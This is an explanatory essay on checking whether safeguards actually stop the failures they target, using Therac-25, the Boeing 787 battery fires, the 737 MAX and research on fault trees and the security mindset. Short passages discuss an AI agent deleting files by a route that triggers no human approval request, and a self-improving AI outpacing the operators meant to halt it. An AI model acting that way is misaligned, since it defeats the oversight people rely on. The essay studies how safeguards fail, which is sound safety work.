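# How to check that a safeguard prevents the failure it was built for, in AI and other engineering

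## The gap between a possible failure and a working safeguard

A safeguard is a device, rule, procedure or training method meant to prevent a failure or limit its harm. Examples include relief valves, aircraft checklists and filters that keep an AI model from giving out instructions for making weapons. Checking a safeguard means finding out whether it stops the failure it was built for, under the conditions in which that failure would occur.

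Engineers sometimes skip that check without noticing. Someone points out a way the system could fail, someone else names a sound design rule for that kind of failure, and the team builds something that follows the rule and stops discussing the problem. This can have serious consequences. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes several safeguards that the manufacturer trusted but that did not stop the overdoses.

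### Terms

A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. Thomas (2013), in the hazard analysis slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, adds that the state leads to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions, so a hazard need not cause harm every time. In a steam boiler, pressure above what the shell can hold is a hazard.

A failure mode is one way a system can fail, and several failure modes can lead to the same hazard. For example, the boiler's thermostat may stick and leave the burner on, or scale may block the outlet pipe. Engineers derive safeguards from design principles, which are general rules such as redundancy (having a spare), isolation (keeping trouble in one part from spreading to others) or human approval. For the boiler, the principle might be to let pressure out before it does damage, and the resulting safeguard is a relief valve.

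How good the valve is depends on its coverage and its probability of failure on demand. Coverage is the set of conditions under which the valve stops a stated failure. It may cover a slow rise in pressure but not a sudden one, because the opening limits how fast steam can escape. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the valve does not work when needed, for instance because it has rusted shut.

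A very low probability of failure on demand can hide poor coverage. Suppose that the valve sticks once in 1,000 demands, and that one demand in ten comes from a surge too fast for any valve of that size. The chance that the valve fails to protect the boiler on a demand picked at random is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009,

or about one in ten, which is a hundred times worse than the figure for sticking. Buying a better valve hardly helps. With one that sticks only once in 100 million demands, an improvement of five orders of magnitude, the sum comes to 0.100000009. That is still one in ten.

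### Four steps and where they break

Written out, the reasoning that takes people from a worry to a safeguard has four steps:

1. This failure is possible.
2. This principle deals with failures of that kind.
3. This safeguard applies the principle.
4. So the safeguard prevents the failure.

The first three statements can all be true, or close enough to true that nobody objects, while the conclusion is false.

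Sometimes a safeguard works on a principle that addresses a different failure. A valve that responds to pressure, for example, doesn't protect a boiler from overheating when it runs low on water. Leveson's lecture notes on system safety, *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (2006), list another device for that purpose, a plug that melts when the water drops too far and lets the steam escape. Redundancy can also address the wrong failure. A spare helps when a component wears out, but software errors are design errors, as Leveson's notes point out, so a second copy of the same program contains all of them.

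In other cases the principle suits the failure, but the safeguard applies it badly. For example, someone might set a relief valve to open only above the pressure that bursts the shell. With electronic monitors, the usual problem is a lack of independence. A monitor should be separate from what it monitors, but it generally needs access to the information it checks, and Leveson points out that this access can corrupt the information.

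A safeguard can also fail because it meets conditions it wasn't designed for. For example, a valve sized for slow pressure rises may not be able to relieve a fast one. Leveson makes the same point about monitoring, which depends on assumptions about how the system behaves and which errors can occur. If the designers of the monitor and the main device share a wrong assumption, the monitor will miss the errors that result from it.

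Finally, the safeguard may create a new hazard. A relief valve that vents into the boiler room can scald anyone standing there. Leveson gives the example of a French weather balloon with an emergency self-destruct mechanism, which could do harm if someone triggered it by accident.

The same steps appear in work on AI. Suppose that an AI agent could delete a company's files. Its developer starts from the principle that human approval prevents unwanted actions, has the product ask an employee to click "approve" before each action, and concludes that the files are safe. Whether they are depends on what the employee can see when clicking, how many requests have come in that day, and whether the agent can delete files by a route that triggers no request. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single AI safety technique guarantees a high enough level of safety,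 partly because every technique depends on fallible things such as the people who write the safety code. The paper favours defence in depth, which means using several protections so that the system stays safe if some of them fail. Defence in depth is also a design principle, so a developer who adopts it still has to show that the particular protections stop the particular failure.

A team can also make the opposite mistake and treat a possible failure as a likely one. *Definitions and Terminology*, a book chapter on the vocabulary of safety, defines risk as the expected severity of harm, a definition it traces to a 1711 paper by Abraham de Moivre. On this definition, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 100 people counts for 0.0001 deaths a year. A failure with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of killing one person counts for 0.01, a hundred times as much. A team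 that adds a safeguard for every imaginable failure may concentrate on the dramatic case and neglect the ordinary one. Added safeguards also have drawbacks. For redundancy alone, Leveson's notes list extra weight, maintenance, a greater tendency to operate when nothing is wrong, and complexity that itself causes failures. In AI research, an experiment in which a model misbehaves under specially arranged conditions shows that the behaviour is possible, but separate evidence is needed to establish how often it would occur in normal use.

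### The Therac-25 and its software interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the Therac-25 and had a commercial version ready in late 1982. Hospitals installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. She and Turner worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and had to infer much of what they say about how AECL developed and tested its software.

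The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, both produced from the same electron beam. In X-ray mode, the beam hit a target, and the resulting X-rays passed through a cone-shaped filter, the flattener, which evened them out. The flattener also absorbed many of the X-rays, so this mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. A rotating turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. Its X-ray position held the target and flattener, and its electron position held magnets that spread the beam over the treatment area. A third position, "field light", held a mirror for lining up the patient with ordinary light, and the beam was supposed to stay off there. The hazard was that if the high-current beam came on while the turntable was anywhere but in the X-ray position, it would reach the patient without passing through the flattener.

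Makers of these accelerators had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks, which block an action while a dangerous condition holds, to make sure the turntable was in place before treatment began. AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. Leveson and Turner write that AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

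The reasoning had four steps: the beam could come on with the turntable out of place, interlocks prevent that, a software check is an interlock, and therefore the beam would not come on at the wrong time. The mistake was in the third step. The principle of the interlock was sound, but its good record came from hardware that was effective because it worked separately from the computer. AECL kept the principle but gave up that independence in the Therac-25, where the same computer positioned the turntable and checked its position.

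In March 1983 AECL analysed the safety of the machine with a fault tree. The analyst puts a hazard at the top of the tree and works down through its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. Each branch ends in an event simple enough to be given a probability. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate and, when they are small, adds them at an OR gate. Leaving a cause out under an OR gate therefore has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

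AECL's analysis left out programming errors. AECL assumed that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced these errors, so any that remained need not be counted. It also assumed that software does not wear out, and that the computer goes wrong only because of faulty components or random disturbances from alpha particles and electromagnetic noise. The fault tree did include boxes for "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and "Computer selects wrong mode", with 4 × 10⁻⁹. According to Leveson and Turner, who give no unit for these numbers, the report justified neither. If the second is a chance per treatment, it means one wrong selection in 250 million treatments. A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated a little over 500 patients when it had the first of two fatal overdoses, three weeks apart.

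The assumption about wear was true but irrelevant, because a programming mistake is present from the first day. AECL had calculated the risk from random faults in the computer's hardware and treated the result as the whole risk from the computer. Its reasoning therefore failed at the second step, because the calculation covered a different failure.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, goes much further. She writes that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, a probabilistic risk assessment had persuaded decision makers that the accident could not happen. She wants engineers to design for the worst case instead. She points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as a model. It accepts only evidence that someone can verify, which excludes predicted probabilities. In its first 54 years, the programme lost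 no submarines, whereas the Navy had previously lost one every three years on average.

That record is impressive, but it is the record of a whole programme, so it doesn't show how much the ban on predictions contributed. Leveson's sample also consists of accidents, so it leaves out systems with equally confident assessments that never had one. And a designer who gives up on likelihoods entirely has little defence against treating every possible failure as a likely one. The 1983 fault tree does establish a narrower point, that a calculated probability covers only the causes the analyst included.

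### The Hamilton accident

The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not.

Seven weeks after that accident, on 26 July, an operator at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, started a treatment, and the machine stopped after five seconds. The screen showed "H-tilt" and indicated that the patient had received no dose. The machine had gone into what AECL called a treatment pause, which an operator could end by pressing a single key, P. Faults that the software classed as more serious led to a "suspend", which required a complete reset. The operator pressed P after each pause until the fifth, when the machine suspended the treatment. A technician found nothing wrong. The patient complained of burning in her hip,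 and an AECL technician later estimated her dose at between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single dose.

The pause was also a safeguard, but it created a hazard. Operators had got used to pressing P to resume treatment because stoppages were common and rarely had consequences for the patient. A therapist at another clinic reported around 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. When a stoppage followed an overdose, pressing P could deliver another.

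AECL could not reproduce the fault. Its engineers suspected that one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position had briefly failed. They wired in the error conditions they thought the malfunction required and found real weaknesses. A single wrong bit from the switches could leave the computer with an ambiguous position, and a plunger meant to lock the turntable could extend when the turntable was well out of place. AECL then changed how the switches signalled the position, so that the computer could still read it correctly if any one switch failed, and added a software check that the turntable was moving when it should be. In its report and in letters to hospitals, the company claimed that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude".

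In its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on the accident, the company also wrote that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". Leveson and Turner find the two statements hard to reconcile. They guess that the analysts got the large number by taking the probability that a microswitch fails, typically 10⁻⁵, and combining it with the other interlocks through an AND gate. If one switch failure used to be enough and the new design requires a second, independent failure of the same kind, the probability falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, a drop of five orders of magnitude.

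The claimed 100,000-fold improvement may have been right for switch failures, but it could hold for overdoses only if faulty switches had caused practically all of them. If the switches had accounted for half of the risk, a perfect switch would have halved the total. If they had accounted for 99 percent, it would have cut the total by a factor of 100. For a factor of 100,000, everything else that could leave the turntable in the wrong position for the beam, including the software, must have contributed less than one part in 100,000 of the risk beforehand. AECL had no evidence for that. It had competently applied a sound principle, tolerance of a single fault, to a component that it only suspected. Its conclusion failed because nobody had established that a faulty switch had injured the patient.

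Others asked for a safeguard that did not depend on the diagnosis. In September 1985, a consultant hired by the clinic recommended a potentiometer, a sensor that would check the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November, the Canadian radiation protection authority asked AECL to install an independent interlock. It also asked that dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment rather than pause it, so that nobody could continue by pressing P. AECL did not install an independent interlock at that time. It kept the pause and lowered the number of retries from five to three.

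The change to the switch, and the large safety improvement claimed for it, made a real overdose harder to recognise. The hospital in Yakima, Washington, received the modifications in early September 1985. In December a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip after a treatment. The staff wrote to AECL, whose technical support supervisor replied with two pages of reasons why the machine could not have caused it. The staff considered a reaction to chemotherapy and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes, but they recorded the cause as unknown. Their physicist later explained that they had not believed in an overdose because of the new safety devices and the letter claiming that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude.

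### The later overdoses and the errors behind them

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for "e" for electrons. This was a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter, pressed return several times to keep the other values, saw the message "beam ready" and turned the beam on. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P to continue the treatment. The patient had felt something like an electric shock from the first shot and was getting up from the table to find help when the second one hit him. The operator was outside the shielded room and couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Simulations later put his dose at 16,500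 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

After the first of these accidents, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without seeing Malfunction 54. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the trigger by working through the procedure with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. The decisive factor was typing speed. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to produce the message at will, and an AECL engineer who tried the next day could not reproduce it until Hager told him to go faster.

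The program ran several tasks at once, which communicated through shared variables. Leveson and Turner explain that one variable held the mode and energy in two bytes. One task used the low byte to position the turntable, and another used the high byte to set the beam. After setting the beam's parameters, the program took about eight seconds to set the bending magnets, but it checked for changes by the operator only during the first part of that time because it cleared a flag too early. If the operator went back, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the turntable was in the electron position but the beam had X-ray settings. Leveson and Turner could find nothing in the software that compared the two. This kind of fault is called a race condition, because the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first.

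Here the software worked under the assumed conditions, with an operator who entered a prescription once and in order, but it failed when a practised operator quickly corrected a typing error. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) reproduces this in a formal model. The researchers represented the operator's work as a sequence (choose the mode, confirm it, fire the beam) and required that the X-ray beam fire only with the flattener in place. The modelled machine meets this requirement when the operator follows the sequence. It also tolerates some departures, such as extra presses of the enter key, but it violates the requirement when the operator goes back and selects the mode again.

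The other protections at Tyler failed in different ways. The chambers that measured the dose saturated under such a concentrated beam and then read low, so they did not cover the doses that mattered most. The intercom and the video monitor would have covered the situation, but both were out of order, which is a failure on demand. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), in which a medical physicist recalls an accident that killed two patients, describes two more failures. The error message was obscure, and the machine did not shut itself down permanently.

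Yakima had its second overdose on 17 January 1987, from a different error. The operator had turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, and then gave the "set" command to return it to the treatment position. While the machine was getting ready, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times, and each pass added 1 to a one-byte variable. Another task checked the turntable's position only if that variable was not zero. A byte holds values up to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the command during such a pass. The beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path, and a patient prescribed 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

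If the command arrives on a random pass, this check has a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 256, or about 0.4 percent, which anyone could have calculated from the code. The reasoning failed at the third step. An interlock on the turntable was the right principle for this hazard, and the operator did nothing unusual, but the program implemented it with a counter where it needed a fixed value.

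An FDA official, Ed Miller, noted after a call with AECL that the same thing had probably happened in Hamilton, and that the microswitch changes had not really solved the problem. Leveson and Turner also think that software probably caused the Hamilton overdose, because the machine's behaviour and the injuries were so similar. They add that nobody can now determine which error caused it, or which caused the overdose in Marietta or the first one in Yakima.

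The Therac-20 offers something close to a controlled comparison for the Tyler error, because its software contained the same mistake. Frank Borger, a physicist at a centre in Chicago that used a Therac-20 for teaching, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started on the machine. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings, and then to the same error that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20 the error was a nuisance, because the independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. Leveson concluded in a 2017 article that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, since that depends on the system around it. The Therac-20's years of use were evidence about its software together with its hardware interlocks, but AECL had carried over only the software to the Therac-25.

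Leveson and Turner write that most software accidents come from faulty requirements, such as a condition that nobody thought to specify, and comparatively few from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. When the requirements are faulty, the program may do exactly what its designers asked, because the mistake in reasoning came before anyone wrote the safeguard.

In February 1987 the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. By then AECL had announced that it would add a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, regardless of what the software was doing, and the potentiometer that the Hamilton consultant had recommended seventeen months earlier. A new safety analysis included the software this time, but it assigned every kind of software event the same rate, 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. Leveson and Turner compare that to giving every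 possible failure of a car the same rate. They think better of how AECL handled beam spreading and energy selection. An outside consultant had read the code for both functions and found no path to a wrong result, but the code was too complex for him to have much confidence in that finding, and AECL fitted both functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

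## Why capable engineers stop checking too early

AECL's first fault tree for the Therac-25 left out programming errors. Five years earlier, three psychologists had shown how easily people overlook such omissions, which is one reason competent people stop checking too early. They also overrate how well they understand devices, work in organisations that want reassuring results, and look only for the failures they can imagine.

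### Causes missing from the diagram

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran an experiment using a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. They described it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). A group of 93 college students saw a tree with six branches and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each category on their own tree. The researchers warned all three groups that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

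A student who noticed the missing causes would have counted them under "all other problems". The average estimates, in percent, show how far the students fell short of that:

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | No starting system, ignition or mischief (29) | No battery, fuel or engine (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
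| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other" if students had allowed for the missing branches | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The students who saw the full tree attributed 39 percent of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief. When the researchers deleted those branches, students attributed only 6.2 points more to "all other problems", about a sixth of the missing 39, and the rest to the causes still listed.

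If a team working from this shortened tree found a perfect remedy for every cause on it, the team would have dealt with 86 percent of starting failures by the estimates of the students who saw the same tree, but only 53 percent by the estimates of those who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall.

The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics gave "all other problems" 21.5 percent, when they should have given it 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but in their data the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with only 16 percent for the students. That difference is imprecise because the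 two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern: people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still didn't allow fully for what was missing.

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the habit of judging an event likely when examples come easily to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also tested whether ambiguous categories or the tree's credibility could explain it. Credibility matters in engineering because someone reviewing a colleague's fault tree may reasonably assume that it includes the main causes.

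Experts can also misjudge how wrong they might be. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as good as the engineers thought, and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

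### Knowing what a device does and how it works

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people also overrate their understanding of everyday devices, a mistake known as the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale and used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

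Participants rated their understanding of devices higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers reported that experts and children also overestimate their understanding.

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers et al. (2023) ran three preregistered studies. People who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. If the exercise had only exposed gaps in their knowledge of zippers, their ratings for snow should not have changed, so explaining something may lower people's confidence in general. An engineer who has to explain an interlock may become more cautious without discovering which part she has misunderstood. To find the mistake, she has to compare her explanation with the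 code or the drawings.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, and an explanation of radio waves wouldn't help. Similarly, an engineer can know that an interlock keeps a beam off without knowing that the interlock relies on a counter that rolls over to zero.

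It is less clear how much of this applies to professionals at work. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes that scientists' understanding may not be so different from laypeople's coarse explanations. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may think they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. Similarly, each engineer on a large project could assume that a colleague knows the details. But these experiments on objects like zippers don't measure how much an engineer overrates her understanding of a safeguard she has spent two years designing.

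### Safety work that cannot find a problem

A team may do a lot of safety work and still learn nothing from it. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call an activity probatively blind if it gives people more confidence in safety than its ability to reveal real problems justifies. They apply the term to particular uses of a technique, because the same technique can be informative on one project and probatively blind on another.

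In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a parked Boeing 787 in Boston, and nine days later another failed in flight and forced an emergency landing. In both batteries, one cell short-circuited and overheated, and the overheating spread to its neighbours. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had inspected every battery with a CT scanner, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays. It was looking for stray debris and for wrinkles in the cell windings, and it rejected fewer than one battery in a hundred. Investigators later found that the scans could not show either defect at the resolution settings used, so passing was no evidence that a battery was free of them. They also took apart batteries that had been in service and found numerous defects.

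In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a battery cell to cause a short circuit. From this one documented test, it concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells or start a fire. Thales, which designed the subsystem containing the batteries, relied on GS Yuasa's figures in its risk calculation. Boeing relied on Thales's calculation, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. None of these reviews tested GS Yuasa's conclusion, although each looked like a further check.

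According to Rae and Alexander, the assessment put the rate of cells venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. The two failures came within the first 52,000 hours. Even if the true rate had been a thousand times that limit, the chance of even one failure in that time would have been only about 1 in 200.

Safety work can even make people forget a danger they already know about. In 2009 the Australian government began paying contractors to insulate private homes. At a meeting that February, industry representatives told the programme's staff that people in New Zealand had died while installing reflective foil. The staff then held risk workshops, the second with outside consultants, and produced a risk register that left out training and workplace safety. Four people died on the programme's projects between October 2009 and February 2010. Two of them were electrocuted because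 installers had fastened the foil with metal staples.

Rae and Alexander think that such failures happen partly because safety work is supposed to find out whether a system is safe but also has to convince customers, managers and regulators that it is. Many project teams plan their schedules as if no test will find a problem. When a test gives a bad result, it is easier for the analyst to suspect the test than the system if everyone already believes in the system and a delay would be expensive. Completing the required procedure can also become a goal in itself.

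They present these causes as hypotheses, and the evidence doesn't support more than that. They studied four disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them well, and did not compare them with projects that had no accident. Their criteria for identifying blind activities are also too broad. An activity qualifies if it was meant to provide information about safety and left the organisation's beliefs unchanged. A good test of a sound battery can meet both criteria if the organisation already believed the battery was sound. It is more useful to ask whether the test would have come out differently if the battery had been defective.

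### Imagined attacks and hidden assumptions

Even an organisation that wants to find problems is limited by what its people can think of. According to a maxim often called Schneier's law, anyone can design a security system that they cannot break themselves. Designers look for weaknesses with the same knowledge and assumptions they used to build the system, so finding none is weak evidence that none exist.

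The security specialist Bruce Schneier argued in *The Security Mindset* in 2008 that engineers think about how to make things work, whereas security specialists think about how to make them fail. His example is a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by post. A friend was surprised that ants could be ordered by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote on the card.

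Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks that imagining attacks and blocking each one is only the easier half of this skill. He calls this half "ordinary paranoia" and explains his view in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The harder half is to reduce the number of assumptions that have to be true for the system to be secure.

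An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that someone will steal the file a computer uses to check passwords, so he encrypts it and hides the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and an attacker may be able to make it do so. Hiding more keys doesn't help much, because an attacker who can read the disk directly may find them all.

The better solution is to store no passwords. The computer puts each password through a one-way hash, a function that is easy to calculate but very hard to reverse, and keeps only the result. When someone logs in, it hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored one. Security then depends on the strength of the hash and on users choosing passwords that are hard to guess, rather than on keeping the file secret. The dialogue still recommends protecting the file, in case the hash turns out to be weak.

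The dialogue also shows why ordinary use is a poor test against an attacker. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input then has about a one in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of triggering the fault, so even at a billion inputs a second, nobody would expect to see it before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to work out one of those inputs directly.

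Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI system that improves itself. Its developers might assume that it will improve slowly enough for an operator to notice and stop it. He would remove that assumption by having the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. This introduces two other assumptions, that the system measures its improvement correctly and that the suspension works. Yudkowsky says that two true assumptions are better than one false one, but acknowledges that the system might not work as intended.

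Neither essay provides evidence that people with a security mindset build safer systems. Schneier describes a university course that tried to teach it, but he doesn't measure whether the students' designs improved, and he says he has only speculated about how much of the skill is innate. Yudkowsky's expert warns that a listener may not understand the distinction even after an explanation, which makes it hard to test. Some readers of Schneier's essay objected that good engineers already think about failure. One of them answered that engineers mostly consider storms, floods and overloads, while security specialists consider intelligent opponents. That difference is plausible, but it is still an impression. The case for hashing passwords is stronger because anyone can compare what a thief learns from a file of passwords with what he learns from a file of hashes. That comparison doesn't depend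 on any theory about how experts think.

### Principles that cover a whole class of failures

No team can test every safeguard against every failure, and engineers rely on general principles all the time, often with good results. If they had to predict every cause of an accident before trusting a design, they could never build anything complicated.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that such prediction is often unnecessary. The paper responds to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. Perrow thought safety devices make this worse by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the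 core melted.

Dulac and colleagues accept the criticism of redundancy but reply that Perrow overlooked the alternatives. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify the design, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong cable. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Dulac and colleagues consider redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive approaches, citing Leveson's own textbook. They also argue more generally that hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accidents without a complete list of causes. For example, designers can see that a ship needs lifeboats without knowing everything that might sink it.

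The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz centred what he called inherently safer design on removing hazards. If a plant stores no toxic gas, then corrosion, a bad weld or a tired operator cannot cause a tank of it to leak. Memory-safe programming languages apply a similar idea to software. Programs in C or C++ can accidentally read or write beyond the memory set aside for a piece of data, and attackers exploit such errors. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by checking the program when it is compiled or run, so programmers don't have to guess where the next one will occur.

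In these cases the argument doesn't depend on a complete list of causes. If the gas isn't there, it can't leak, even in ways nobody thought of. AECL's five-orders-of-magnitude claim, by contrast, could be true only if faulty switches had caused practically all of the danger. Engineers can also check directly, without waiting for an accident, what the plant stores or whether the password file contains passwords. GS Yuasa's scans didn't directly show the defects they were supposed to find.

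The limits are also easier to state. Rust, for example, lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe", where the compiler no longer guarantees that memory access is correct, so reviewers know where to look. Memory safety doesn't stop a program from correctly carrying out the wrong instruction. Lifeboats work for many causes of sinking, but not if the ship goes down before the crew can launch them or leans so far that half of them are unusable.

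Removing one hazard can also create another. Refrigerator manufacturers replaced toxic and flammable gases with chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer in a kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. The substitution prevented poisonings and fires from the old gases, but engineers needed a separate check to find out whether the new ones caused other harm.

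## State the failure and what the safeguard must do to stop it

The first step is to write a coverage claim, which states which failure the safeguard is supposed to stop, by what means and under what conditions. The claim should be specific enough that someone could show it to be false. "The relief valve protects the boiler from high pressure" is too vague because it doesn't specify how fast a pressure rise the valve can handle.

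### The parts of a coverage claim

Someone writing a coverage claim has to answer seven questions:

1. What is the failure?
2. What chain of events leads to it?
3. At what point in the chain does the safeguard act?
4. What must it detect?
5. How fast must it act?
6. How strongly must it act?
7. What conditions do these answers assume?

Suppose that a boiler runs at 10 bar, its shell can hold 20 bar, and its relief valve opens at 12 bar. The thermostat sticks, scale blocks the outlet, and the pressure climbs by 0.1 bar a second. Once the pressure reaches 12 bar, the valve has (20 − 12) / 0.1 = 80 seconds to stop the rise. It must also release steam at least as fast as the boiler produces it, say 2 kilograms a second. The claim could then read:

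> If the thermostat sticks and scale blocks the outlet, the relief valve opens at 12 bar and, within 80 seconds, releases at least 2 kilograms of steam a second. The pressure therefore stays below 20 bar. This assumes that the boiler has its original burner and that nothing blocks the valve.

An inspector can check each number, and an engineer who wants to fit a larger burner can see that the claim would no longer hold. They can also use the numbers to find failures the valve would not prevent. If a surge raises the pressure by 10 bar a second, the valve has only 0.8 seconds to open, so one that takes two seconds would open too late.

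The same questions apply when the safeguard is a person. The person has to understand the failure to detect it, and needs the means and authority to act strongly enough to stop it. Assuming that a trained person will do the right thing does not answer these questions.

### Pilots as a safeguard on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor made the flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise this failure and correct it in time.

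The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aircraft's large engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots also adjust, or trim, the stabilizer so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

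A high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to make MCAS move the stabilizer. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. To stop this from repeating, they had to disconnect the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches and then trim by hand.

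The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations and reviewed Boeing's safety analysis. The table compares Boeing's assumptions, as described in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), with what the crews faced.

| Question | Boeing's assumption | What the crews faced |
|---|---|---|
| What is the failure? | Unintended nose-down trim up to the limit of MCAS, whatever the cause | Repeated nose-down trim from a false sensor reading that also set off other warnings |
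| What must the pilots detect? | A turning trim wheel, a change in flight path or a heavier column | The same signs, plus a shaking column and alerts about speed and altitude |
| How fast must they act? | Immediately | MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction |
| How strongly must they act? | Without exceptional skill or strength, using the column or trim, and the cutout switches if the trim continued | Over 20 nose-down movements in six minutes (Lion Air); steady pulling on the column even after using the cutout switches (Ethiopian) |
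| What conditions apply? | Trained crews follow procedures from memory | No guidance on MCAS in manuals or training (Lion Air); written instructions but no formal training (Ethiopian) |

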